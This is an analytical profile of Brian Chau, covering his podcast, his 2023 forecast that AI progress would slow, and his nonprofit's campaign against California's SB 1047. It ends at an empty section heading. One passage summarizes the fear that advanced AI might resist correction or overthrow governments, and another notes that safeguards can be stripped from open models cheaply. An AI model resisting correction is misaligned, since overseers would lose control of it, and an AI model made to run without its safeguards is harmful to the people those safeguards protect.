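# Brian Chau: from mathematics to Substack writing and AI policy advocacy

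## Training in mathematics and the start of From the New World

Brian Chau is a Canadian writer, podcaster and former machine learning engineer who became one of the few people in Washington paid to argue for more artificial intelligence. In 2024 Chau co-founded Alliance for the Future, a nonprofit that opposed most new regulation of AI, and became its executive director. By August 2026 Chau had left it and was running Effort News, which uses AI to search public records. Chau came to AI policy from pure mathematics, by way of a podcast about failing institutions, and made claims along the way that readers can now check.

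"One of the few" is Chau's own description, from *How AI is Reinventing Investigative Journalism*, an interview on the podcast Infinite Loops. It is more accurate for nonprofits than for Washington as a whole. IBM and its allies were already lobbying Congress against strict rules in 2024, according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

### Mathematics and engineering work

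Chau mentions on Infinite Loops having a degree in pure mathematics, starting machine learning (building programs that learn tasks from data) in high school, and later working as a machine learning engineer. Khan (2025), introducing Chau on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, identifies the university as Waterloo, in Ontario, and calls Chau a former software engineer.

Chau's author note at The Federalist, a conservative online magazine, matches his entry on Alliance for the Future's staff page, *About Us*, almost word for word, so both probably come from one text that he supplied. None of these biographies names an employer, a project or a year, so the information about his degree and engineering jobs seems to come from Chau himself, directly or through an editor. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but "machine learning engineer" could mean years of training large models or a short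 spell with small ones. The difference matters a little because his later writing on AI progress relies on what engineers in the field supposedly know.

One credential has an independent record. The biographies mention "international awards in computer science", and a guest biography on Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of brian chau* describes Chau as tied for the youngest Canadian to win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a yearly contest in which high school students write programs to solve algorithmic problems. The University of Waterloo's *2017 Canadian Computing Olympiad Summary* (2017) lists a Brian Chau of Woburn Collegiate Institute, in the Toronto suburb of Scarborough, among the gold medalists at that May's national contest and on the team for the international one. The university's list of past teams shows the same student winning gold in Tehran that summer.

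Pretti (2017), one of the team's leaders, reports in *IOI 2017* that Brian placed 17th overall and was about to begin Grade 10. The teammate who came 13th was about to start university. The name, the medal and the unusual age all fit the podcast biography, so this is almost certainly the same person. The medal is strong evidence of talent for mathematics and programming, but weak evidence about anything in AI policy.

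The school record also helps estimate the missing dates. A student who enters Grade 10 in September 2017 normally finishes high school in June 2020 and a four-year degree in 2024. Chau launched a podcast in April 2022 and was running a Washington nonprofit by early 2024. Chau either completed the degree faster than usual or studied while also writing and working in engineering, and some overlap seems likely either way.

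### From the New World

From the New World is Chau's newsletter and podcast on the subscription publishing platform Substack. The directory Sidestack gives the newsletter's motto as "See the world as it is, not as you wish it to be." Chau released a one-minute announcement, subtitled "The Podcast About Institutions", on April 27, 2022, and the first three full interviews on May 2, according to Play Podcasts' episode list for *From the New World*. Chau hosted as "Cactus", which was also the newsletter's original Substack address, and posted on Twitter as @psychosort. An episode title from February 2023 includes Chau's full name, but podcast directories still list Cactus as the author.

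The overview page for *From the New World*, by Cactus, lists 118 episodes up to June 16, 2025, with about 250 hours of audio and a median length of two hours. The total is slightly high because it includes the announcement, several reruns and at least one episode from another podcast. The longest episode, a June 2025 compilation of conversations with the political writer Richard Hanania, lasts five hours and 46 minutes. Several early interviews end with the same two questions, about what needs more order and what needs more chaos.

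### What the early episodes argued

In 2022, Chau focused on why agencies, universities and companies full of intelligent people do things that few of those people would defend, and he said little about AI.

The economist Robin Hanson was among the first guests, in an episode called "How Global Elites Manufactured Stagnation and How We Escape". Much of the conversation is about prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Hanson has promoted these markets for decades, yet few organizations use them. His general explanation, also found in the book *The Elephant in the Brain*, is that people hide their motives even from themselves. A manager may sincerely claim to want accurate forecasts and still have more to lose than to gain from them.

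Hanson and Chau also discussed why institutions rot, and Chau quoted Hanson's comparison of law with software in a later essay. Programmers add features to an old program haphazardly, and each addition ties more of its parts together until the program is hard to change. In Hanson's view, legal systems seem to age in the same way. This mechanism is plausible, but it fits badly with the word "manufactured" in the episode's title, which implies that somebody wanted the result. Rot of this kind can happen without anyone intending it. If nobody is to blame, the remedy is to simplify the rules, and replacing the people in charge won't help much.

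Hanania's first appearance, published the same day, put more of the blame on law and on activists. It included the claim that civil rights law had "made everything illegal". The claim starts from disparate impact, a doctrine under which an American employer can be liable for a neutral rule or test that screens out one group more than another, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The argument is that almost any hiring standard has some such effect, so almost any employer is exposed, and the people who decide which cases to pursue gain a great deal of power over everyone else. But "everything" is an exaggeration, because the law lets employers defend a test by showing that the job requires it, though the cost of that defense is real.

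Hanania also argued that activists control policy because they care more than ordinary voters do, and that institutions become more liberal because most committed activists are liberal. Chau didn't simply take the conservative side in this conversation. The chapter list includes a segment called "Why Cactus Distrusts the Right", and the episode's title describes "groomerism", the habit of accusing opponents of preying on children, as a right-wing version of wokeness.

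The third case is the pandemic. In August 2022 Chau talked for three and a half hours with Zvi Mowshowitz, a game designer and blogger who had been forecasting the course of COVID. They discussed how the Centers for Disease Control had hindered testing, and Mowshowitz tied such failures to "immoral mazes", an idea that builds on *Moral Mazes*, Robert Jackall's study of corporate managers. In an organization with many layers of management, people get promoted by looking good to the layer above, so those who reach the top have spent their careers attending to appearances and have little contact with the task itself. The explanation has the advantage of applying to companies as much as to governments, but for that reason it can't by itself show that government is worse.

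Chau introduced an interview with the journalist Jacob Siegel as the first of three with guests who disagreed with Chau much more than usual, and told listeners to expect a quarrel. Chau (2022), in *Nils Gilman*, talked for over three hours with an editor of the magazine *Noema* about why the United States struggles to build things. They discussed the Food and Drug Administration and the difference between centralization and bureaucracy.

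Chau kept writing about this theme after he turned to AI. In *Political Theory for the Institutional Left Part 3*, Chau (2025) calls the Democrats "the party of mediating institutions" and argues that their large projects pass through far more middlemen than Republican ones do. A companion essay in From the New World describes how independent agencies, career civil servants and nongovernmental organizations all shape a policy before it takes effect.

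Chau's later politics follow fairly directly from these views. Somebody who believes that agencies accumulate rules they can't undo, and that activists steer them, will expect the same of a new AI regulator. The first sign of this came in May 2022, half a year before the release of ChatGPT, when Chau discussed "regulation as vengeance" with the analyst Samo Burja. The show notes link to a guide to the European Union's planned AI law. The argument doesn't establish how dangerous AI is, and if the danger is large enough, a bad regulator might still be better than none.

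### Guests and audience

The podcast's guests varied widely in some respects. Freddie deBoer, a writer on the economic left, criticized progressive organizations on the show in July 2022. The 2023 show notes collected at Play Podcasts' *From the New World* include the economists Noah Smith and Bryan Caplan, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and the geneticist Razib Khan, who invited Chau onto his own show in 2025. They also include Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and political writer who wants to replace American democracy with something closer to rule by a chief executive. In July 2023 Chau talked with two editors of the magazine *Aporia* in an episode titled "Three Hereditarians Debate Immigration". Hereditarians hold that genes explain much of the difference between people in traits such as intelligence. Chau's choice of guests later drew criticism, most prominently in *Alliance for the Future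 director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*, published by the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

Chau seems to have recognized some of the difficulty. The Yarvin episodes were taken down during Chau's time in Washington and restored in May 2025, with a note that listeners had been asking for them.

The podcast's audience size is hard to estimate. Castbox, a small app, shows 43 subscribers and 3,186 plays for *From the New World*, by Cactus, but these figures are a poor guide to its audience on Substack, Apple or Spotify. One reviewer on the podcast's Apple page writes of following nearly the same people on Twitter as Chau does and enjoying hearing them talk to each other. Such listeners probably make up much of the audience. They are likely to be in or near the technology industry, read Substack, and distrust official expertise without agreeing on what should replace it.

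The guests may have been more useful to Chau than the listeners. Jon Askonas, a politics professor who appeared in March 2023 to argue that politics follows technology, later joined the board of Alliance for the Future. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen appeared that September in an episode called "The Time to Fight for AI is Now".

By then the show had turned to AI. In February 2023 Chau reposted an appearance on another podcast, Moment of Zen, about why ChatGPT gave left-leaning answers. Chau argued there for pluralism, roughly the idea that people should be able to choose among AI models with different outlooks instead of relying on one company's idea of the truth. The subject was still who controls institutions, but the institution was now an AI company instead of a university.

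### Effective accelerationism and the dispute over AI risk

Chau was joining a debate about AI that was already divided into camps. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose members favor developing technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Effective altruists had done much to raise the alarm about AI. Guillaume Verdon, who earned a PhD at Waterloo and founded the AI hardware company Extropic, co-founded e/acc and posted about it as "Based Beff Jezos".

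The economic part of the e/acc case is that growth has relieved more misery than caution has, so delay leads to more deaths. Another part is closer to metaphysics. Verdon treats life and civilization as matter becoming better at capturing and using energy, and the growth of intelligence, human or not, as a continuation of that process. But a physical tendency doesn't determine what people should want, and Transformer reports that Verdon has professed indifference to human extinction. Chau more or less accepted the economic argument without the physical one, though Verdon sat on the board of his nonprofit.

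The people on the other side worry about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning*, Chau uses a definition from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which describes AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable work, at human cost or less. The argument is roughly that companies are trying to build AGI, and if progress continues, systems more intelligent than people will follow. Nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system will pursue the goals its makers intend. A system with other goals might resist correction, and in Chau's summary of the fear, it could overthrow governments or cause catastrophic damage, for example with nuclear or biological weapons. Since a loss on that scale might be permanent, many who accept the argument want rules for the most advanced models before anyone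 has seen the harm. Open Philanthropy has spent tens of millions of dollars on Washington think tanks and researchers who work on AI and biosecurity.

Skeptics of regulating advanced AI models had different objections. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chaired the House AI task force, told Politico that being scared of the models was not enough to legislate on, and asked what the threat was. His Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, called requiring licenses for them "the wrong path". On Infinite Loops, Chau remembers two camps in the Washington debate, one that thought AI was no big deal and so needed no regulation, and one that thought AI would change the world and so wanted to ban it. Most of Chau's allies were in the first. His description of the second camp is unfair, since a license is a long way from a ban, but he does identify something odd about the coalition: many of those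 defending AI in Washington expected rather little from it.

In June 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft bill that would require top AI companies to write and carry out plans against catastrophic risks, as Politico (2026) reported. AI safety groups criticized it anyway because it would override state rules on AI developers. Chau had first contributed to the dispute in 2023 with a series of essays challenging the premise that progress would continue and predicting that machine learning was about to slow down.

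## The 2023 forecast that AI progress would slow down

Chau's first substantial argument about AI concerned computer chips. In *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1*, he tried to show that the methods behind recent progress were reaching their limits, so people who expected AGI soon, whether they hoped for it or feared it, were extending a trend that couldn't last. He wrote it in 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model. He also posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, signing the introduction "Brian". The post told effective altruists that they generally overestimated the speed of AI development and should significantly lower their odds of AGI.

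Chau planned three parts, on hardware, algorithms and data. It is unclear whether he published the second and third, and the copy of part 1 that Alliance for the Future hosted on its website still lists both as forthcoming. This leaves a gap in his case, because his conclusions are about AI as a whole but the published argument is almost entirely about hardware. On algorithms and data, he said only that he believed "similar patterns of deceleration" were at work.

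### Parallel processing and the one-time gain

Running an AI model is mostly arithmetic on long lists and grids of numbers. Adding two lists of a thousand numbers takes a thousand additions, and since none depends on another, a thousand small processors could do them all at once. Chau calls this parallelization and considers it the most important source of speed in machine learning. It works at several levels. A chip can multiply whole grids of numbers, a company can run separate parts of one model on separate machines, and engineers can divide the task itself, as when a self-driving car tracks moving vehicles and fixed obstacles in different processes.

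Ordinary processors do little work in parallel. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed for drawing detailed images, do a great deal, and researchers who switched to them immediately got a severalfold increase in speed. Nvidia released CUDA, a tool for programming its GPUs at a low level, in 2007, and added a library for machine learning in 2014. Google announced its own specialized AI chips, called TPUs, in 2016. Chau objects when people cite Moore's law to explain this progress. That law is about how many transistors fit on a chip, and he attributes most of the improvement in AI hardware to arranging chips for parallel work. If he is right, the long and steady record of Moore's law offers little reassurance that AI hardware will keep improving, since a company can only switch to a better arrangement once.

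He makes the same point about software. Programmers write in languages people can read, and other programs translate their code into instructions for the chip. The translated code can need orders of magnitude more instructions than hand-written code. Chau compares this to powering the world's largest flashlight from a nuclear plant, shining it on solar panels and sending the panels' electricity to the public. Engineers removed this waste by writing kernels, small pieces of low-level code tuned for one operation, but they can remove it only once. A great engineer may write a slightly faster kernel than a junior one, but Chau thinks that difference is tiny compared with the junior engineer's improvement over the automatic version.

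Each kernel fits a particular operation, so researchers prefer to experiment with operations that already have fast code, and a model built on new operations starts at a disadvantage. Chau calls this side effect a curse and expected it to push the field toward small refinements of existing designs.

The narrow claim about low-level code holds up fairly well. A forum comment headed *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* examines the share of a chip's theoretical maximum that large training runs achieve. That share has barely changed, and the commenter estimates the total gain from this kind of engineering at about twofold, while the original post had allowed for up to twentyfold.

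Chau's evidence that progress in the chips themselves was slowing is weaker. He cites a comparison of Nvidia products in which industrial chips improved most in 2016 and 2017, while consumer chips improved most in 2019, the latest year covered. He takes this to mean that consumer products lag behind industrial ones, but the pattern rests on about four data points and could be noise. Chau also quotes the chip research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Google's TPUv4 and Nvidia's A100, both major AI chips at the time, could not have been designed with large language models in mind. He uses the remark to cast doubt on Google's claims about its chips. But if SemiAnalysis was right, chip designers still had room to specialize their chips for these models.

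### The cost of a model ten times larger

Parallelization usually spreads the same amount of calculation over more chips, and moving data between the chips takes additional time and electricity. The last step of Chau's argument was that the top laboratories had so far been short of people who knew how to divide up the work, and would soon be short of money for hardware instead.

He relies here on SemiAnalysis's estimates for two dense models, which use all of their parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) on every piece of text. The last two rows below are not in the estimates and assume 20 tokens, or word fragments, of training text per parameter, a common ratio at the time.

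| | 1 trillion parameters | 10 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | about $300 million | about $30 billion |
| Nvidia A100 chips | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Training time | about 3 months | over 2 years |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 200 trillion |
| Operations | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |

It may seem odd that a model ten times larger should cost a hundred times as much. The reason is a standard approximation for training compute, the amount of calculation that training takes:

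C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it, which gives the 6. A larger model needs more text to make good use of its size. If D grows in proportion to N (D = kN), then C ≈ 6kN², so ten times the parameters means a hundred times the compute. This matches the hardware figures of ten times as many chips running for about ten times as long.

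The arithmetic is fine, and the worry was not new. *On AI and Compute* covers an earlier round of the debate, which began when OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI projects was doubling every three and a half months. Ryan Carey pointed out that the compute a dollar could buy was growing four to twelve times more slowly. Companies were keeping up the trend by spending more, which even one the size of Google or Amazon couldn't do indefinitely.

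The $30 billion figure, though, is what one particular approach would cost at 2023 prices. Chau agreed with SemiAnalysis that better model designs could make training more efficient and raise the limit, and he mentioned sparse matrix multiplication, which skips some of the arithmetic, as a topic for part 2. He also granted that new growth in one area can make up for a slowdown in another, but argued that manufacturing, transport, chemistry and medicine had all slowed anyway, and that even the doublings of Moore's law had taken longer and longer.

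AI companies later used more or less all of these workarounds. One was the sparse model, often called a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. If a model with 10 trillion parameters uses a tenth of them for each token, N in the formula is 1 trillion, and training on 200 trillion tokens costs about $3 billion instead of $30 billion. Such a model is usually weaker than a dense one of the same total size, so the real saving is smaller. noze's *DeepSeek* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its models this way and reported training costs far below those of its competitors.

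Companies also got more out of their data, and from 2024 they relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI used this method to produce o1, which reasons at length before it answers. The quality of the practice problems matters a great deal, and MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* relays the view that they improved because laboratories learned which ones to build and used enormous amounts of AI labor to build them. The companies also spent more. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces OpenAI's chart of o1's scores on a mathematics contest, in which each equal gain in accuracy still requires multiplying the compute, but it also concludes that scaling has clearly worked.

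### The forecasts and the objections

Chau ended with predictions specific enough to check:

- Progress in AI generally "is slowing down or close to slowing down."
- The methods behind the current pace have largely stagnated or will probably do so within ten years, which means by 2033.
- The chance of AGI by 2043 is under 5%.
- Economic forecasts should assume that AI will stay relatively close to its current abilities.

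He also warned that overregulation could stop AI progress altogether. He said that even with no further improvement, the models of 2023 would amount to an economic revolution once people adopted them widely.

Chau's probability of under 5% over twenty years is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. He says that the hardware data is far from complete and that he doesn't expect anyone to draw a definite conclusion from it. He also says that evidence can rule a story out but can't show that it is the only possible one. These sensible cautions point toward a wide range of outcomes, but his estimate leaves very little room for being wrong, and he gave it before making the case on algorithms or data.

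A reader on the forum went through the essay's obstacles and found no strong evidence that any of them was a serious barrier. On chips, the reader preferred a longer data series from the research group Epoch AI, in which the computation available per dollar had doubled every two or three years for nearly two decades. On kernels, the reader couldn't find an argument for the claim that the easy gains were gone, and expected AI programming assistants to start writing kernels. That would lift Chau's curse, because a new design could have fast code from the beginning. On algorithms, the reader cited estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving every 9 to 16 months.

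Cutting the cost of the $30 billion model a hundredfold would take between six and seven halvings. At these rates, that would take 13 to 20 years with cheaper chips alone, or five to nine with better algorithms alone. Together they would take roughly four to six years, bringing the 10-trillion-parameter model down to $300 million between 2027 and 2029, before counting any increase in budgets. The calculation is optimistic in one respect because, as the reader noted, the research on algorithms measures how cheaply people can match an existing level of performance, and the gains may not carry over fully to the most advanced models. Even so, the cost Chau saw as a barrier was falling quite fast, and he never estimated the rate.

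The same reader sympathized with the conclusion. They had once argued that progress would soon slow and lost ground to people such as Sam Altman who predicted otherwise, but they still considered a slowdown possible and perhaps likely. They worked on the faster scenarios because those seemed the most dangerous and the most neglected. Given the forum's view of risk, I think this is a better reply to Chau than any of the technical points, because it doesn't depend on knowing who is right about chips.

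### The January 2025 restatement

For a while the forecast looked credible. By December 2024, people in the industry were openly asking whether making models larger still made them much better. Willison (2024), in *19th December 2024*, recommended an essay on the question by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, and observed that no big laboratory had made a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. Attention was moving to inference scaling, which lets a model do more computation when it answers. Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* makes a version of the argument about data that Chau had left for part 3. It suggests that feeding language models more text may bring severely diminishing returns, and compares the models to a person who has already read and understood ten well-chosen books on economics.

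On January 29, 2025, Chau returned to the subject on Khan's podcast, in an episode subtitled "Two years into the AI-age, and no doom in sight". In *Brian Chau*, Khan summarizes him as arguing against catastrophism and claiming that scaling had started to hit diminishing returns and that applying more resources to the same problems would not be enough to keep making AI more powerful.

This is a weaker claim than Chau's 2023 claim that AI progress in general was slowing. He was now saying that one way of making progress was becoming less effective, which most people in the field could accept without expecting any slowdown.

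"Diminishing returns" is also ambiguous. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern proposes that it should mean doing worse than the known scaling laws predict. These laws relate a model's error to the compute used to train it, and the returns they describe have always diminished. If error falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), then ten times the compute reduces it by about 11%, and reducing it by another 11% takes ten times as much compute again. Anyone who planned around such a curve had already allowed for this increase. To show that something had gone wrong, Chau would have had to show that models fell short of the curve, but part 1 doesn't compare them with it.

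The interview also covered DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models had just alarmed investors. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* judges R1 to be on par with OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price, and reports that Nvidia lost 18% of its value, or $589 billion, on January 27. The episode supported Chau's newer doubts about brute force, because DeepSeek had caught up more through clever design than through sheer size. But it weakened his 2023 essay's claim that the cost of hardware would come to limit progress, since DeepSeek had avoided much of that cost.

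Chau kept following these developments. The show notes on Play Podcasts for a June 2025 episode on reasoning models link to the DeepSeek-R1 paper and to a paper on models that improve by setting problems for themselves.

### The record by late 2026

The claim that progress was slowing has proved wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon" as the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) finds that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Most of METR's tasks involve software, where AI is unusually strong, so the figure may overstate progress elsewhere.

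Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a useful check on the forecast because it combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI (September 2026) found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of that trend, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026). Progress arguably slowed in 2023 and 2024, but the slowdown did not last.

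Chau's advice to economists has failed along with his forecast. A forecaster who followed it in 2023 would have assumed that AI models would not get much better than GPT-4, and would now be wrong about which jobs AI can do, whatever happens to the growth statistics.

The claim about methods stagnating isn't due until 2033, and it could still come true in some form. A comment on *A Bear Case* estimates that around 2030, give or take a few years, companies will no longer be able to scale by raising more money, and compute will then grow only as fast as chips improve. This is close to what Chau had in mind, but the commenter draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that if compute grows fastest before 2030, much of the chance of a transformative advance also falls before then. Chau's wording is also a problem, because he wrote about the methods in use at the time, and those can plateau one after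 another while AI keeps improving, as long as people keep finding new ones, as they have so far.

Seventeen years remain until 2043, and a long time horizon on software tasks falls far short of the broad definition of AGI that Chau adopted. But his estimate of under a 5% chance of AGI by then depended on a slowdown that didn't happen, and without the slowdown it looks much too low. If 2043 ends without AGI, that will be only weak evidence for his estimate, since people who put the chance at a third would also have expected that outcome.

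## Founding and running Alliance for the Future

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) launched in early 2024 with an article on X, which argued that "stagnation has been the root cause of our greatest national problems" and proposed open-source AI development with very few restrictions as the solution. AFTF planned to take this message to reporters and lawmakers. On its website, it described itself as a coalition formed to oppose "the escalating panic around AI."

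Chau became executive director. The chairman was Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who runs an AI startup that has not yet announced its product. The other board members were Jon Askonas, the politics professor from Chau's podcast, and Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc co-founder. Metzger and Verdon both ran AI companies, so they had a business interest in AI policy as well as a philosophical one. Alliance for the Future's staff page also lists Van Lindberg, an intellectual property lawyer, and Neil Siefring, a former senior staffer in the House of Representatives. That version of the page dates from after Chau left, so one or both may have joined later.

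AFTF is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby without a fixed limit but usually can't offer its donors a tax deduction. This status suits a group whose main work is defeating bills. A 501(c)(4) doesn't have to name its donors publicly, and AFTF's website gives no budget or list of funders, so it is unclear who paid for the work or what Chau earned. Chau's biographies call him an executive director, never a registered lobbyist. Most of his visible work at AFTF consists of interviews, essays and appeals to the public, which don't by themselves make someone a lobbyist under federal law.

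### The case against regulating AI

Politico interviewed Chau in March 2024, about a week after the launch. The interviewer had first heard of AFTF as "an effective accelerationist nonprofit" and asked if that was right. Chau answered that e/acc had positions on the meaning of life and the future of humanity, while AFTF was a practical organization with a much smaller scope. Chau had no ill will toward the movement. The distinction is fair in terms of doctrine, but outsiders were always likely to conflate the two because Verdon was on AFTF's board.

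Chau's main argument was about how to define AI. He prefers the term "machine learning", and described it to Politico as a statistical process, almost like doing statistics or economics research over and over. The same process produces ChatGPT, plans deliveries and analyzes company data. A law that regulates the process will therefore apply to all of these uses, though legislators tend to have chatbots in mind. The other uses matter a great deal to the economy, but few people defend them because hardly anyone notices them.

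This is a real problem in drafting AI laws. California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines an AI model as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Spam filters and programs that plan delivery routes both meet that definition. The bill avoided the problem by applying its duties only to far larger models. Chau's argument therefore works well against laws that regulate every use of machine learning but poorly against laws with a high threshold, including SB 1047, which AFTF spent much of 2024 fighting.

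He also argued that the law should target people who misuse AI, because stopping a few bad actors isn't worth harming the vast majority of users, who are innocent. Chau said he would support, or at least not oppose, a law that did this and barely affected anyone else. This is sensible for fraud or harassment, since the police can find the offender afterwards and the threat of punishment deters others. It is less convincing for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because punishment comes too late and the offender may not care about being punished. Chau doubted that AI would become that dangerous, partly because he forecast that progress would slow, and people who shared this doubt had little reason to want rules on the models themselves.

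Chau refused to choose one "real" definition of open source and said that any company contributing to the open-source community was doing some good. Experts had told him that the First Amendment protects published code and data, and probably also a model's weights (its parameters), though he acknowledged that this was more disputed. He would strongly oppose any law that stopped companies from publishing weights, even if the courts disagreed.

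Chau expected AI to attract a broader political coalition than cryptocurrency had, because voters could see its uses in their own lives and politicians of either party could tell constituents about its practical benefits. He did not oppose all government involvement, and later that spring he praised a bipartisan plan led by Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, for prioritizing AI research funding over restrictions.

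### The campaign against SB 1047

Opposing California's SB 1047 became AFTF's main campaign. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Its three co-sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a serious risk from AI. Chau called the center an extremist organization and treated the bill as its project, usually without mentioning the other two sponsors.

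The dispute broke out around the end of April. Senators had last amended the text on April 16, and that version applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train or could match the performance expected of such a model in 2024. The trillion-parameter model that Chau had discussed in 2023, at a cost of about $300 million, would have been just above the 10²⁶ threshold.

The developer of a covered model could claim an exemption if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Otherwise, the developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol, test the model, and add reasonable safeguards before release. A capability was hazardous if it made certain harms much easier to cause, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or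 nuclear weapons, and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

AFTF described a much harsher bill in its call to action. In the passages that Transformer quotes, AFTF warned of an "unaccountable" new office, the Frontier Model Division, that would have "police powers" and could jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research." Chau added in his impact analysis that the bill concentrated power, "even military power", in the division. He also called the bill "doomsday-driven" in an article for Reason, and claimed that legislators had fast-tracked it.

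The last claim can be checked against the bill's timeline. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), Wiener points out that he had published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and that more than three months remained for amendments. The Senate passed the bill on May 21 and the Assembly didn't vote until August, an ordinary pace.

### Police powers and prison

Under the April text, the Frontier Model Division would have been an office in the state's Department of Technology with no police powers. It would have reviewed developers' paperwork, published incident reports and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. Only the Attorney General could sue, and only a court could impose a penalty. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million. The closest thing to military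 power was probably a provision for the division to appoint a committee to advise the governor on when to declare an AI emergency.

In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation*, Mowshowitz calls AFTF's description false, "to put it mildly", and also denies that the bill created a new regulatory agency. On the second point, Chau was closer to the truth than Mowshowitz. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the division as "a state entity to oversee the development of these models." Developers without an exemption had to implement the division's guidance, and the division could charge them fees to cover its costs. Most people would call an office that writes binding guidance a regulator, even if another official enforces it. AFTF would have had a decent argument if it had claimed only that the bill created a new regulator.

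The claim about prison had some basis in the bill, which required developers to certify certain statements to the division under penalty of perjury, a crime. A company claiming an exemption had to certify its reasons, and a company without one had to certify its compliance every year, with the signature of its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The bill's official summary describes the bill as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury." Chau also cited a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that the change could cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in additional incarceration.

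But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes California's perjury standard, under which a defendant must have willfully stated that something was true while knowing it was false. A researcher who trained a model and was wrong about what it could do would not meet that standard. Wiener's letter makes the same point, and Mowshowitz adds that California saw only a handful of perjury prosecutions in 2022. The committee's estimate doesn't support AFTF's version, because it concerns what convictions might cost, not whether honest mistakes would lead to them.

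A more careful critic could still have worried about the provision, because nobody knows how to prove that a large model lacks a dangerous ability. An executive certifying that the company could "reasonably exclude the possibility" would be signing something uncertain, and Brookings mentions warnings that an ambitious prosecutor might exploit this. AFTF could fairly have told its supporters that executives could face criminal charges for lying to the state about safety tests, and that some lawyers feared abuse. It may have avoided that description because it gives people much less reason to call a legislator than the threat of prison for doing research.

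### Better objections to the bill

Chau also claimed that the bill's backers "literally specify that they want to regulate models capable of competing with OpenAI." The bill's text never mentions OpenAI, and Mowshowitz rightly rejects the quotation. Chau seems to have had in mind the performance test, which would cover a startup that found a cheap way to match the largest models of 2024. Mowshowitz answers that the bill was meant to make capable models safe, however they became capable.

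That is a good answer for 2024, but the test would have reached smaller companies each year. A developer could match a 2024 model with a tenth of the compute after about two and a half to four and a half years, at the pace of algorithmic progress cited by Chau's critic on the Effective Altruism Forum. Chau made a similar argument, predicting that the bill would cover a wide range of models within roughly four years, largely because compute was getting cheaper.

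Chau's better argument against SB 1047 depended on continued hardware progress, which fits badly with his 2023 forecast to effective altruists that such progress was running out. If that forecast had been right, a bill with this threshold would have remained a problem for only a few very rich companies.

The bill did let developers claim an exemption for a model that was no more capable than one already known to be safe, so by 2027 or 2028 most models at the 2024 level might have qualified. But the model had to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks, and a startup whose model did better on even one would have had to make the case for its safety from the beginning.

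Chau also objected to the bill's treatment of "derivative models", which included any modified copy of a model and any combination of a model with other software. In his example, an AI writes a harmless introductory email, a criminal adds a link to malware, and the AI's developer might be liable for the attack. The example is weak, because the bill concerned capabilities that make enormous harms much easier, and criminals can already write an email. But the definition was still too broad. Someone could take a published model, train it for longer than its original developer had, and leave that developer responsible for the result. Mowshowitz considered this the bill's most serious flaw and credited Chau with raising an important point about it. He suggested making the second developer responsible once it had used a quarter of the original compute, or 10²⁶ operations if that was lower.

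The two sides disagreed most about open models. Some critics believed that developers would have to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which is impossible after publication, but the April text covered only copies in the developer's custody, control or possession. Dean Ball, in *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, makes a narrower argument that is harder to dismiss. He accepts that no existing model would have been unlawful, but says that future open models near the frontier would be, because users can strip the safeguards from an open model. According to Brookings, this takes 45 minutes and costs less than $2.50. If a future model could help someone build a biological weapon, its developer would have had trouble arguing that publishing it was reasonable. Supporters of the bill could reply that nobody should publish such a model. Chau said in the Politico interview that he would oppose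 anything preventing the publication of weights, a position that did not allow for that exception.

### Transformer's article on Chau's remarks

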